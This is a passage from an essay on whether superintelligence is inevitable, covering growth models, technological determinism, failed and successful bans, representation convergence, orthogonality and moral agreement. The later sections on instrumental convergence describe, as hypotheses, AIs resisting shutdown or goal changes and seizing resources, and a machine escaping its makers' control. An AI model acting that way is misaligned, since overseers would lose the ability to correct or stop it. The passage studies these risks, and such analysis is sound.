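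*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) shows that the same record also fits a series of periods of steady exponential growth. In Hanson's preferred version, the economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and is now moving to an industrial mode that doubles every 6.3 years. A sum of four exponentials misses the data by 1.8 percent on average, compared with 10 percent for a smooth curve that goes to infinity. But the sum also has more adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit easier.

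If economic growth is modeled as a sum of exponentials, the starting point changes the date of each revolution. Farming doubled every 860 years in this model, so if its initial share of the economy had been a tenth as large, it would have overtaken hunting nearly 3,000 years later. Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size. If the next mode speeds up growth as much as earlier ones did, the economy would double every week or two. He bases this projection on only three past changes, one of which concerns the growth of animal brains.

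Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* tests the claim that growth rates rose steadily with output from the start of farming until the 20th century. In the later discussion, Garfinkel said that the alternative he thought most likely was less tidy than Hanson's, with uneven growth in each era below a rough upper limit. Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that all of these may be over. But he pointed out that such jumps can also lead to a singularity if each new growth mode is faster and arrives sooner than the last.

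His own model cannot explain the industrial revolution as ordinary luck. When the model is fitted only to earlier data, output in 1820 falls at the 95th percentile of its predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 is also surprisingly high.

Better statistical methods may not settle this, because the early data are poor. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates Kremer and Roodman both use, wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." For income before 1500, Roodman mostly assumed that it rose with population. His series therefore shows income per person falling after the Black Death, when historians think it rose in Europe. Raising or lowering all the figures within their estimated errors moves his median date only between 2043 and 2050, but that test assumes that growth follows the smooth curve.

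### Computing through war and depression

Kurzweil makes a similar claim about computers, arguing that two world wars and the Great Depression did not affect the growth in computing power per dollar. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he describes "a smooth progression for 110 years", beginning with the machines that processed the 1890 American census, and a trillion-fold gain over the last century.

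His graph is too coarse to show that the shocks had no effect. Around the time of the Depression, computing power per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. If the Depression had stopped all progress for five years, later machines would be two doublings, or a factor of four, below the trend. The graph is logarithmic and covers a trillion-fold gain, which is about 40 doublings, so the gap would be 5 percent of its height. That is easy to overlook among machines of very different designs.

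The trend was not constant either. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil wrote that doubling took three years at the start of the 20th century, two years around 1950 and about one year by 2004. The wars may even have helped, since armies wanted computers. The graph is good evidence that these disasters did not stop progress in computing, but it can't show how much they sped it up or slowed it down.

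### Why the acceleration ended

World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. With r equal to 2, the time left until population becomes infinite is 1 divided by the growth rate. The peak rate implied an infinite population in 48 years, or 2016. The 2020 rate implied one in about 95 years, which postponed the projected date to 2115.

Economic output has also lagged behind the curve. Roodman's model gives a median date for the explosion of 2031 using data through 2000 and 2047 using data through 2019, so 19 more years of data pushed the predicted date back by 16 years. Income per person in the United States has grown by a steady 1.7 percent a year since 1820. American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, which slowed total economic growth.

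Kremer attributes the slowdown in population growth to rising income, not to war, disease or tyranny. The feedback loop between population and technology had survived the Mongol invasions and the Black Death, but it weakened because richer parents had fewer children. A trend that has survived large shocks can therefore still change course for other reasons.

However, the slowdown does not prove that the acceleration is over for good. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) argues that growth accelerated partly because more output led to more people and therefore more ideas, and that it has been steady since partly because birth rates fell and more output now mostly makes each person richer. AI could restore the earlier feedback if companies can spend extra output on machines that do the work of additional researchers and workers, and so raise output again.

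We can't work out from the past how strong the repaired loop would be, because that depends on AI. Ancient farmers needed about twenty years to raise a new worker, while adding AI workers requires chip factories. Forecasts therefore differ enormously. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add roughly 1 percent in total to American output over ten years, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay near 5 percent until AI suddenly kills everyone, in which case there would be no warning in economic statistics.

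### From islands to laboratories

AI laboratories are much less isolated than Tasmania was. They hire each other's staff, read many of the same papers and buy similar chips. Kremer's comparison of Belgium and Zaire fits them better. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but was richer because it could use technology from everywhere. Isolated regions like Tasmania are a better guide to what might happen if laboratories or countries stopped learning from each other.

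According to Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, Tasmanian society lasted for 10,000 years in isolation until the modern world abruptly destroyed it. The Tasmanians might eventually have developed farming and cities, but a society with a long head start reached them before they did. If AI developers follow similar paths at different speeds, the leader could likewise decide what happens to the others before they catch up.

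The recoveries from plague and war are a less reliable guide to advanced AI. Millions of survivors kept useful knowledge after those shocks, whereas advanced AI depends on a few chip factories and data centres. These could take years to rebuild, though people would probably try if they still knew how. None of the past shocks came from a technology that could resist attempts to recover, so humanity's survival of the Black Death is very weak evidence about its chances against a hostile superintelligence.

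## The argument that it will come whatever people choose

World population growth recovered from plagues and conquests, then slowed because parents had fewer children. People might also decide not to build superintelligence. Many who expect it answer that such a decision would achieve little, because somebody else would build it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. Each advance toward it gives a large advantage to whoever makes it.
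3. If some people refuse to make an advance, their rivals will make it.
4. Refusing therefore changes only when superintelligence arrives and who has it first.

This argument is a form of *technological determinism*, the view that technologies arrive in much the same order whatever people want, and that they largely determine what kind of society people live in.

In 1983, Vinge argued only that we could be surer of the singularity than of the process that would lead to it, according to Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). Ten years later he gave competitive advantage as the reason to expect it. He wrote that a law against an advance in automation merely ensures that someone else gets it first, and that progress would continue even if all the world's governments were in "deadly fear" of the result. He also expected competition to weaken safeguards, because rules strict enough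 to make a superhuman machine safe would leave it less capable than machines without them.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reports the same reasoning at West Point, the American military academy. He asked cadets and staff whether their government might try to prevent AI of human level or above. They agreed that it would not, because that would make a foreign power more likely to develop such AI first.

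Historical evidence also supports the idea that rivalry drives technology. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid attack or coercion by others, so leaders do more to speed adoption when competition between states is fierce. But if the pressure to adopt varies with how threatened governments feel, less threatening relations between them would weaken it.

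### Chalmers's argument and its escape clause

Chalmers also gave the most careful argument that superintelligence is possible. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues for three premises, each of which holds unless something he calls a defeater, such as a war or a ban, gets in the way:

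1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. AI+ will follow within decades of the first AI.
3. AI++ will follow within decades of the first AI+.

Together, the premises imply that superintelligence will arrive within a few centuries. Chalmers chose long periods to be cautious. He wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him, but the argument does not depend on a date.

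He gives two reasons to expect AI. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and people will probably learn to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, ought to be able to produce it much faster.

The step to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since parents can't easily improve the process to have more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer isn't obviously extendible either, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

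The step to AI++ depends on proportional gains from one designer to the next, which Thorstad doubts. If each generation is 10 percent more capable than the last, capability grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, capability grows by only about 21 percent in total, however many generations there are.

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into three kinds. *Structural obstacles*, such as diminishing returns, prevent the growth itself. *Correlation obstacles* make the growth uninteresting, for example if programs get better at programming but no better at science or making peace. *Manifestation obstacles* arise when people or machines could build something more intelligent but don't. He calls their causes defeaters and divides them into situational ones, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy, and motivational ones,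 such as reluctance or a ban.

An account of one of Chalmers's talks published by IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology, objects that he attached the proviso "absent defeaters" to every premise and to the conclusion. If a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence, the conclusion would be trivially true. But Chalmers's published definition covers only things that stop intelligent systems from using an ability to create other intelligent systems. If the ability itself runs out because of diminishing returns, that does not count as a defeater, and his premises are false.

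Still, the clause about defeaters sets aside what a determinist has to prove, which is that human refusal would not stop superintelligence. Refusal is a motivational defeater, the kind Chalmers thinks most likely. He doubts that active prevention would work indefinitely but does not rule it out. He adds that AI+ systems might decline to build their successors, either because people designed them that way or because they recognized that being surpassed was against their interests. His argument therefore makes it plausible that superintelligence is possible but leaves open whether anyone can refuse it.

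### Inventions that did not need their inventors

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes the boldest recent claim that people cannot refuse advanced AI. It compares humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. The valley floor stands for AI that can do every job without human help, which need not be a superintelligence.

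All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. They gain if readers believe automation is coming anyway, which is a reason to check their evidence closely but doesn't make it wrong.

Much of the argument concerns inventions that several people made at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886 without knowing of each other's work. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their first jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. By the essay's estimate, enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

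These cases show that an invention rarely depends on one person. If Bell had given up, the world would have had the telephone at about the same time, and Gray might have had the patent. An AI company that closes on principle should likewise expect others to continue. But Bell and Gray were both trying to build a telephone, so their story doesn't show what happens when everyone able to build something agrees not to. The cases are also all successes, because nobody keeps a register of inventions that people could have made but didn't.

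Barnett and colleagues also compare the Aztecs with the Spanish, who met in 1519 after more than 10,000 years of separate development. Both peoples had irrigated fields, cities with street grids, the number zero, money, and monarchs whose officials collected taxes. Barnett and colleagues take these similarities as a sign that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They also cite inventions that distant civilisations made independently, such as the wheel and writing.

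In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago uses the wheel as evidence against the idea that technology comes whatever people choose. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. The Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them over sixty miles long, but had no carts. Historians often explain this by the lack of suitable animals, but Drago replies that people can push a wheelbarrow. His other examples are technologies that disappeared. The Greeks built a geared device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nothing as complex appeared again until at least the fourteenth century AD. The recipe for Roman concrete was lost for nearly two thousand years.

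Drago's title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. Drago also has a commercial interest, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which develops AI meant to serve individual users instead of replacing them.

His cases refute the idea that every society finds the efficient solution once it has the ingredients. They are weaker evidence against the argument about AI, which requires only one willing developer. The peoples of Mexico never had to invent the cart, because the Spanish brought it. Drago objects that spreading an invention isn't the same as inventing it, and rightly adds that no evidence could refute the claim that "everyone will have it eventually". But if one society builds superintelligence, people who fear it will take little comfort in knowing that most others would never have built it.

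### Bans that failed and bans that held

Governments have often tried to hold a technology back. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a back door for the government. Barnett and colleagues report that this policy collapsed within five years, as encryption software spread over the internet.

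Governments failed to contain printing presses, industrial machines and encryption programs, but all of these existed before governments tried, and anyone with the design could make more. These failures are good evidence of what would happen if a thief copied a finished AI, but weaker evidence about whether people could choose not to train one. Some attempts at containment also lasted for centuries, as when China kept silk-making from spreading to the West even though silk was one of the most valuable goods in trade.

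Nuclear power and human cloning seem to be technologies that people refused. Barnett and colleagues answer that nuclear power has substitutes, since a country without reactors can burn coal or gas. They argue that nuclear weapons have no substitute, and that many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. They accept that cloning is a counterexample so far. But cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation.

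These answers narrow the theory. The essay first claims that technologies appear soon after they become possible, and later that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Drago says this makes the theory impossible to refute, because its defenders can always decide afterward that a neglected technology offered no such advantage.

The theory can be tested if people judge the advantage beforehand. It holds for nuclear weapons, since physicists expected an atomic bomb to be enormously powerful before anyone had built one, and the United States built one within a few years. AI resembles nuclear weapons more than cloning in this respect, because companies and governments already expect to profit from it quickly. But nuclear weapons also show that much remains undecided after a technology arrives. Most countries have never built them,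 no country has used one in war since 1945, and the world has far fewer today than at the height of the Cold War.

The essay also underrates the example of cloning, which shows that people can hold back from using a technology for a generation, a very long time in AI.

### The very long run

A delay of that length hardly matters on the scale that the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, sorts the possible futures into four families:

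- *Extinction.* Humanity dies out and leaves no successor.
- *Recurrent collapse.* Civilisation falls and recovers again and again, without ever getting much further.
- *Plateau.* Technology stays near its present level, or levels off before it transforms human life.
- *Posthumanity.* Technology or economic growth changes the human condition radically, either in a sudden singularity or by a slow climb.

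An endless pattern of collapse and recovery looks unstable because civilisation would have to keep collapsing without humanity ever going extinct or reaching posthumanity. If each cycle has a 5 percent chance of ending the pattern in one of those two ways, the chance that the pattern survives a hundred cycles is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent.

Bostrom notes an exception if the chance of escape shrinks fast enough from one cycle to the next. If the chance is 1/4 in the first cycle, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, the pattern has a 50 percent chance of lasting forever. He gives no reason to expect such a decline.

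A permanent standstill at today's level would be a strange coincidence, because change is now unusually fast. If the world economy kept growing as it had in the half century before he wrote, it would be almost fifty times as large by 2100. Something would have to cause a standstill at a somewhat higher level, and he examines three possibilities. A posthuman condition does not seem to violate the laws of physics. Technical difficulty would only delay it, unless every route, including biotechnology and AI, required work that could not be broken into manageable steps.

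The remaining cause is that people decide to stop. Enough people would have to want this, although innovation now seems unstoppable. Their decision would have to bind every country and underground group, and hold for tens of thousands of years. It would also have to be enforced without tools such as mind control or total surveillance, which might change human life so much that the result counted as posthuman. Bostrom does allow that a very stable political system with extensive surveillance powers could preserve a plateau for a long time.

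His *technological completion conjecture* is the general claim that if research and development do not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding one field instead of another would change the order of discoveries, but neglected fields would catch up as better instruments and knowledge made progress in them easier. The conjecture could be false if some capability is too difficult to reach with any amount of effort, or if people keep doing research but never develop one particular technology, as they would under a lasting ban on superintelligence.

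The conjecture is plausible for an abandoned technology that becomes cheaper to develop every century. But it covers only what people will be able to do. Bostrom says the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, laws and cultures, individual choices and luck. People may also gain a capability and not use it.

The instability of collapse and plateau does not make posthumanity more likely than extinction either. If each cycle of collapse and recovery has a 4 percent chance of ending in posthumanity and a 1 percent chance of ending in extinction, four histories in five eventually reach posthumanity. If the chances are reversed, one in five does. So even if the present condition cannot last, it may not lead to a singularity.

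### How many people would have to refuse

A pause of a few decades requires much less than Bostrom's permanent refusal. Suppose each developer able to make the next advance has a 90 percent chance of holding back in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them hold back that year is 59 percent with five developers and about 0.5 percent with fifty. So the claim that some rival will always go ahead is much stronger for a technology that thousands of workshops can build than for one that needs a huge data centre.

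Only a few developers are currently at the frontier of AI, and they depend on a few chip factories, which governments can find and inspect. Skilled people are also scarce. Drago reports that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and reportedly had to add another half billion after he refused. If money alone could produce advanced AI, no company would pay so much for one person.

This bottleneck may not last. AI software keeps getting more efficient, so a given level of ability needs fewer chips each year. If the requirement fell a hundredfold, inspectors looking for giant data centres would have to find ones a hundredth the size. AI may also come to do the work of the scarce researchers. A ban based on today's bottlenecks would have to become stricter over time, and more people would be able to break it.

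The calculation also assumes that developers decide independently, which an agreement would change. A government that would like to stop but fears falling behind can accept a ban if it can check that others are obeying, but one that wants to win even when everyone else has stopped will cheat. The officers at West Point were worried about foreign rivals, but we can't tell from their answer which kind of government those rivals have.

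Being first is also no advantage if the machine escapes its makers' control. Two governments that both believed this would have little reason to race for the final step. But Vinge's argument applies to every advance in automation, including the early ones. A company with a slightly better AI earns money and wins contracts today, and perhaps nobody can tell which improvement will lead to a loss of control.

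A single world authority would remove the rivals. *The Choice Transition*, an essay on how civilisation might come to steer itself, argues that undirected forces such as markets and international tension have shaped most of history. It suggests this could change if powerful actors became much better at foresight and coordination, perhaps with the help of AI. Whoever steered well enough could allow only the successors they approved of, and the shift would probably be permanent. If so, the failure of past bans does not show that future ones must fail.

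One reply is that coordination would have to improve before AI became too advanced to stop, and institutions usually change slowly. Another is that an authority able to stop AI everywhere could also suppress many other things. The essay accepts that the transition might go very badly. Neither reply applies to a temporary agreement among a few countries, which does not need a world government.

An AI could also take the place of the authority. Chalmers considers the suggestion that a single AI+ with a strong desire to build greater AI+ would make a singularity inevitable. He thinks this may be right if that system is the first AI+ to exist. If other AI+ systems came earlier, they might control it and prevent AI++.

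Fisher and Severini distinguish writers who call AI's transformation of society inevitable from those, such as Bostrom, who call it likely if certain conditions hold. They place Sam Altman, who has called the coming future "unstoppable", in the first group. In their view, belief in inevitability makes states and companies race to be first, so if advanced AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, adds that the people who spread this belief also present themselves as the only ones who can keep everyone safe. Such a race can slow down if the belief changes, but one country's doubts will not stop it while others remain convinced.

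### Prevented, delayed or shaped

People who call superintelligence inevitable may mean that nobody can prevent it, that nobody can delay it, or that nobody can change what it will be like. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

There is a fairly strong case that superintelligence cannot be prevented permanently, provided that it is possible and that civilisation survives and keeps doing research. A ban would fail if developers broke it even once, in any year.

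Barnett and colleagues say that barriers will "only delay the inevitable", but they want to hurry because automation could bring cures that greatly extend the lives of billions of people now alive. If a few years matter that much to people waiting for a cure, they matter as much to people who need the time to make AI safe. Drago mocks determinists for recruiting supporters, just as Karl Marx wrote a pamphlet to promote a revolution he thought was certain. This criticism doesn't quite fit Mechanize, whose founders believe their work affects the date, but that belief shows that they treat the date as a matter of choice.

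The claim that nobody can shape the outcome has the least support. The essay asserts that technologies will arrive in "roughly the same order" and much the same manner whatever people choose now. But the design of even familiar machines has depended on who had influence. According to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, household refrigerators run on electricity instead of gas because of the electric power industry's influence over consumers decades ago. Refrigerators might have arrived anyway, but their design was not settled in advance.

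*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize that accepts much of technological determinism, makes the same point with the British Empire. The empire was too costly to last, so the United States, Canada and India would all have become independent eventually. But the United States broke away quickly, Canada gained power gradually, and India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. The reply also points to the plentiful water that has not reached the ocean, some of which has been ice for over a million years. Its human example is the Amish, who still refuse much modern technology. But they live inside a country that uses the technology and protects them, so their example doesn't show that the whole world could abstain.

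The dispute over shaping AI depends on whether people can remain part of the work. Barnett and colleagues compare a person with a better vacuum cleaner, who still has to be in the room, with a thousand robots, which can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They conclude that, in the end, AI that replaces workers will always beat AI that assists them.

Drago answers with the example of renewable energy, which was too expensive to compete until governments subsidised it and producers learned to make it cheaply. He thinks AI that assists people could follow the same course. It has more potential customers than AI sold to employers, so its makers could learn and improve faster. He suggests personal AIs that draw on what their owners know, and powerful but narrow systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

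The comparison is imperfect because a solar panel only has to produce the same electricity as a coal plant at a lower price, while an assistant has to stay more valuable with a person using it than on its own, even as the AI improves. Drago admits that he can't guarantee this. He also warns that the opportunity may be brief, because companies will make tools for ordinary people only while those people still earn enough to buy them.

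## Whether AI systems also converge in goals and in who controls them

Even if nobody can prevent superintelligence for good, two histories could still end with machines that have different goals and that different people control. Bostrom illustrates this in a shorter essay, also titled *The Future of Humanity*. He imagines machines that travel to other planets, build factories there and launch copies of themselves, until a civilisation has turned much of the universe into computers. From outside, the civilisation might look very simple, like a sphere centred on Earth that grows evenly at a good fraction of the speed of light. But the lives and experiences inside it, if there were any, "would depend on initial conditions" and on how it developed from there.

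Every civilisation may face the same physical limits on capability, but those limits don't determine what it does with that capability. An alien astronomer could predict when the edge of a civilisation's expanding sphere would reach the next star without knowing whether anybody inside was happy. Bostrom points out that the far future can even be easier to predict than the near future, just as we may have no idea where a traveller will be after one hour but know where she will be after five.

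### Similar pictures of the world

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph, into a long list of numbers called a *representation*. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that representations become more alike as networks improve, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. The name refers to Plato, who compared what people perceive to shadows on a cave wall. On this hypothesis, pictures and sentences are different shadows of one world, and networks that learn from enough of either arrive at the same statistical model of it.

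Two networks may use lists of different lengths, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network places close together. They used captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model placed closest to it and the ten other captions that a language model placed closest to its caption. The score is the fraction of the ten neighbours that the two models share, averaged over 1,024 image-caption pairs.

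Better language models scored higher, but only up to 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Random choices would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that the most capable ones had similar representations, while the weak ones varied more.

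They suggest that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, that large networks are more likely to find the best one, and that networks favour simple solutions. They also show mathematically that convergence happens in an idealised world where every event produces exactly one picture and one caption. Some networks learn to make the similarity of two inputs, a and b, equal to

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

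plus a constant. P(a, b) is the chance that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are the chances of each. If thunder and lightning occur together eight times as often as they would by coincidence, their similarity is log 8. In the idealised world, pictures of them occur together exactly as often as captions about them, so a vision network and a language network learn the same similarities. Real pictures and captions don't match one to one. Many captions fit the same photograph, and it is hard to see what photograph would convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

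Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that large networks can look more alike than they are. Large networks tend to represent each input as a longer list of numbers, and longer lists match better by chance when the sample is small. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deep networks more chances of a high score. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, recomputed the scores, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

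After this correction, most of the convergence disappeared on measures that compare the overall arrangement of the data. On one common measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but on the measure that counts shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that those shared neighbours may show only rough agreement. Among 1,024 images, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be any other car. Among millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement score between vision and language models, measured on ten neighbours, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models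 kept much more of their agreement. The score between vision and language models held steady only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection.

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models. The newer models no longer became more similar to vision models as they improved on reasoning benchmarks, although the trend partly continued on older language tests. They review work from 2025 in which similarity depended on how much information the two kinds of data shared, and networks could behave alike even when their representations differed.

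*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) still describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the representations are converging to. There is good evidence that very different networks agree roughly, but not that they agree in detail. Today's leading AI systems differ less from one another than a vision model does from a language model. In one of Koepke and colleagues' tests, six language models ordered the items within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Such systems probably do represent much of the world similarly. This may be partly because their developers have similar aims and hardware, which Huh and colleagues list as a possible cause of convergence.

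A shared picture of the world doesn't imply shared goals, though. A doctor and a poisoner can agree about what every drug does.

### Almost any goal

The *orthogonality thesis*, named by Bostrom, holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. A chess program, for example, searches through possible moves and scores each resulting position. If a programmer reverses the sign of the scores, the same search finds the fastest way to lose, and the program predicts how the game will unfold just as well as before. The thesis extends this to intelligence in general, holding that a system's reasoning predicts the results of each action, while its final goal determines how those results are ranked.

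The two parts may not be so separate in advanced AI. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report that Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman wrote in 2022, notes that people seem to store their values in a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought. If AI does the same, its goals may change as it learns. That would make them less stable, but the goals of different systems could still drift in different directions.

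The thesis also concerns only which combinations are possible, so it does not rule out AIs having similar goals in practice. They may well do so if companies train them on similar text and reward similar behaviour. But that similarity would come from similar starting points, so it would not show that AIs end up with the same goals from any starting point.

### The same means to different ends

An AI designed to cure cancer and one designed to calculate as many digits of pi as possible both need chips and electricity. Either will fail at its task if somebody switches it off or gives it another goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources, staying in operation and keeping one's goals unchanged. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill makes the same point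 about people who hold power: "Whatever you value, it helps to continue to have power into the future".

This could explain why Bostrom's sphere would look the same from outside. More matter and energy help with almost any ambitious goal, so civilisations with opposite values might expand in the same way. Matching intermediate aims can also cause conflict, because two AIs trying to acquire the same star have a reason to fight over it.

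The argument is much weaker for limited goals. An AI whose only goal is to book a flight has no use for vast resources, and may have no reason to resist being switched off once it has the ticket. Seeking power also takes effort and provokes resistance, so a weak AI with an ambitious goal may do better by cooperating. Still, if only a few of many AIs have open-ended goals, those few may end up with most of the resources, because the others stop collecting them.

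Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, uses the same reasoning to explain why people with different moral views agree so much today. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both support a cure for malaria. Their agreement could end once everyone is healthy and technology can redesign minds. The first person might then aim for a life of pure bliss with hardly any desires, which the second might consider almost worthless.

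### Whether capable reasoners would agree on ethics

People who expect moral agreement give several reasons. Many moral disputes are partly about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and a superintelligent adviser could tell them who is right. It could also point out errors in their reasoning. Bostrom, whom MacAskill and Moorhouse quote, suggests that even our best philosophers may be like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy. And over the last few centuries, much of the world has moved toward similar values, including support for democracy and opposition to slavery.

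MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that moral reflection with superintelligent advisers will lead everyone to the same views. Two people who start at the same spot will still be close together after each walks ten metres, but may be far apart after each walks a hundred miles. People have done little moral reflection so far, so the similarity of their views today is weak evidence that they would still agree after thousands of years of it. Superintelligent advisers could help each person develop their own views further, and many people would choose advisers who already share those views, as politicians do.

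The historical trend may have causes that won't last. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under intense pressure from the United States government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic. Past moral progress also relied on victims who could protest, but chickens can't organise, and companies could design digital minds that never complain.

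*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is correct, reasoners could come to agree on ethics as they do on arithmetic. But for the agreement to change what powerful people and machines do, several other things have to be true:

1. Capable reasoners can discover the moral truth.
2. They choose to look for it.
3. Believing it gives them a motive to act on it.
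4. That motive is stronger than their other motives.

Philosophers disagree about the third condition. *Internalists* hold that anyone who believes stealing is wrong has some motive not to steal. *Externalists* hold that a person could believe this and have no such motive. If externalists are right, a superintelligence might know everything about ethics and ignore it. If internalists are right, people who like their present goals have a reason not to learn the moral truth. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this may be why we dislike lectures about giving to charity.

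An AI that protects its goals would have the same reason to avoid any inquiry likely to change them, so instrumental convergence could cause the second condition to fail. Finnveden and colleagues describe how an institution could forbid philosophical reasoning that might alter its values. They also accept that all institutions that keep investigating ethics might eventually behave in very similar ways, whatever their starting points. In that case, only institutions that refused to investigate could keep different values.

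If moral realism is false, reasoners have no independent moral truth to find, and each reflects from a different starting point. Even if two people both decide that the best future contains the most pleasure, MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why they would agree on which of countless possible experiences is the most pleasant, or on which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently.

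This is a strong case against full agreement, but full agreement is a very demanding standard. MacAskill and Moorhouse use it because they think only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so even small moral differences could lose much of it. A weaker agreement, for example that nobody should be tortured, is easier to reach and would rule out some of the worst futures, but the remaining ones could still differ.

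### Compromise

People with different goals might still arrive at similar outcomes through trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant, fairly ordinary life in this galaxy, and a small minority want as much happiness as possible anywhere in the universe. The majority could keep the Milky Way while the minority settle all the other galaxies they can reach, and both groups would get nearly everything they want. If one group valued bliss and another valued wisdom, they could create beings that are both blissful and wise.

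Such bargains are hardest for groups that want to use all available resources in different ways. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods. Either may gain more from a deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, than from one with the other, since no act of worship serves both gods. Threats are another danger. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extort resources from someone who does.

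After considering these arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from less than 1 percent of what it could be to between 5 and 10 percent. But trade doesn't remove the influence of the starting point. The terms of a bargain depend on what each side owns and on what happens if they fail to agree, and if one person owns everything, nobody else has anything to offer.

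### One ruler or many

Bostrom calls a world a *singleton* if it has only one independent decision-maker at the highest level. That decision-maker could be a world government, a dictator or an AI. An intelligence explosion could produce a singleton by magnifying a small lead, and the outcome would then depend heavily on the decision-maker's goals. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a surprising number of early readers thought even a global dictator would probably work out what is good and then do it. For that to happen, all four conditions above would have to hold for one person.

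MacAskill gives reasons to expect worse from a dictator than from an average person. Moral progress often comes from open debate, and a dictator never has to hear an opposing argument. People who seize absolute power are also more likely than most to be sadistic or narcissistic.

The starting point might matter less if there are many competitors, because competition could favour the same traits everywhere. Finnveden and colleagues mention the possibility that life spreads through space and evolves toward reproducing as much as possible. Such selection would make outcomes more alike, and it could produce one that nobody wanted.

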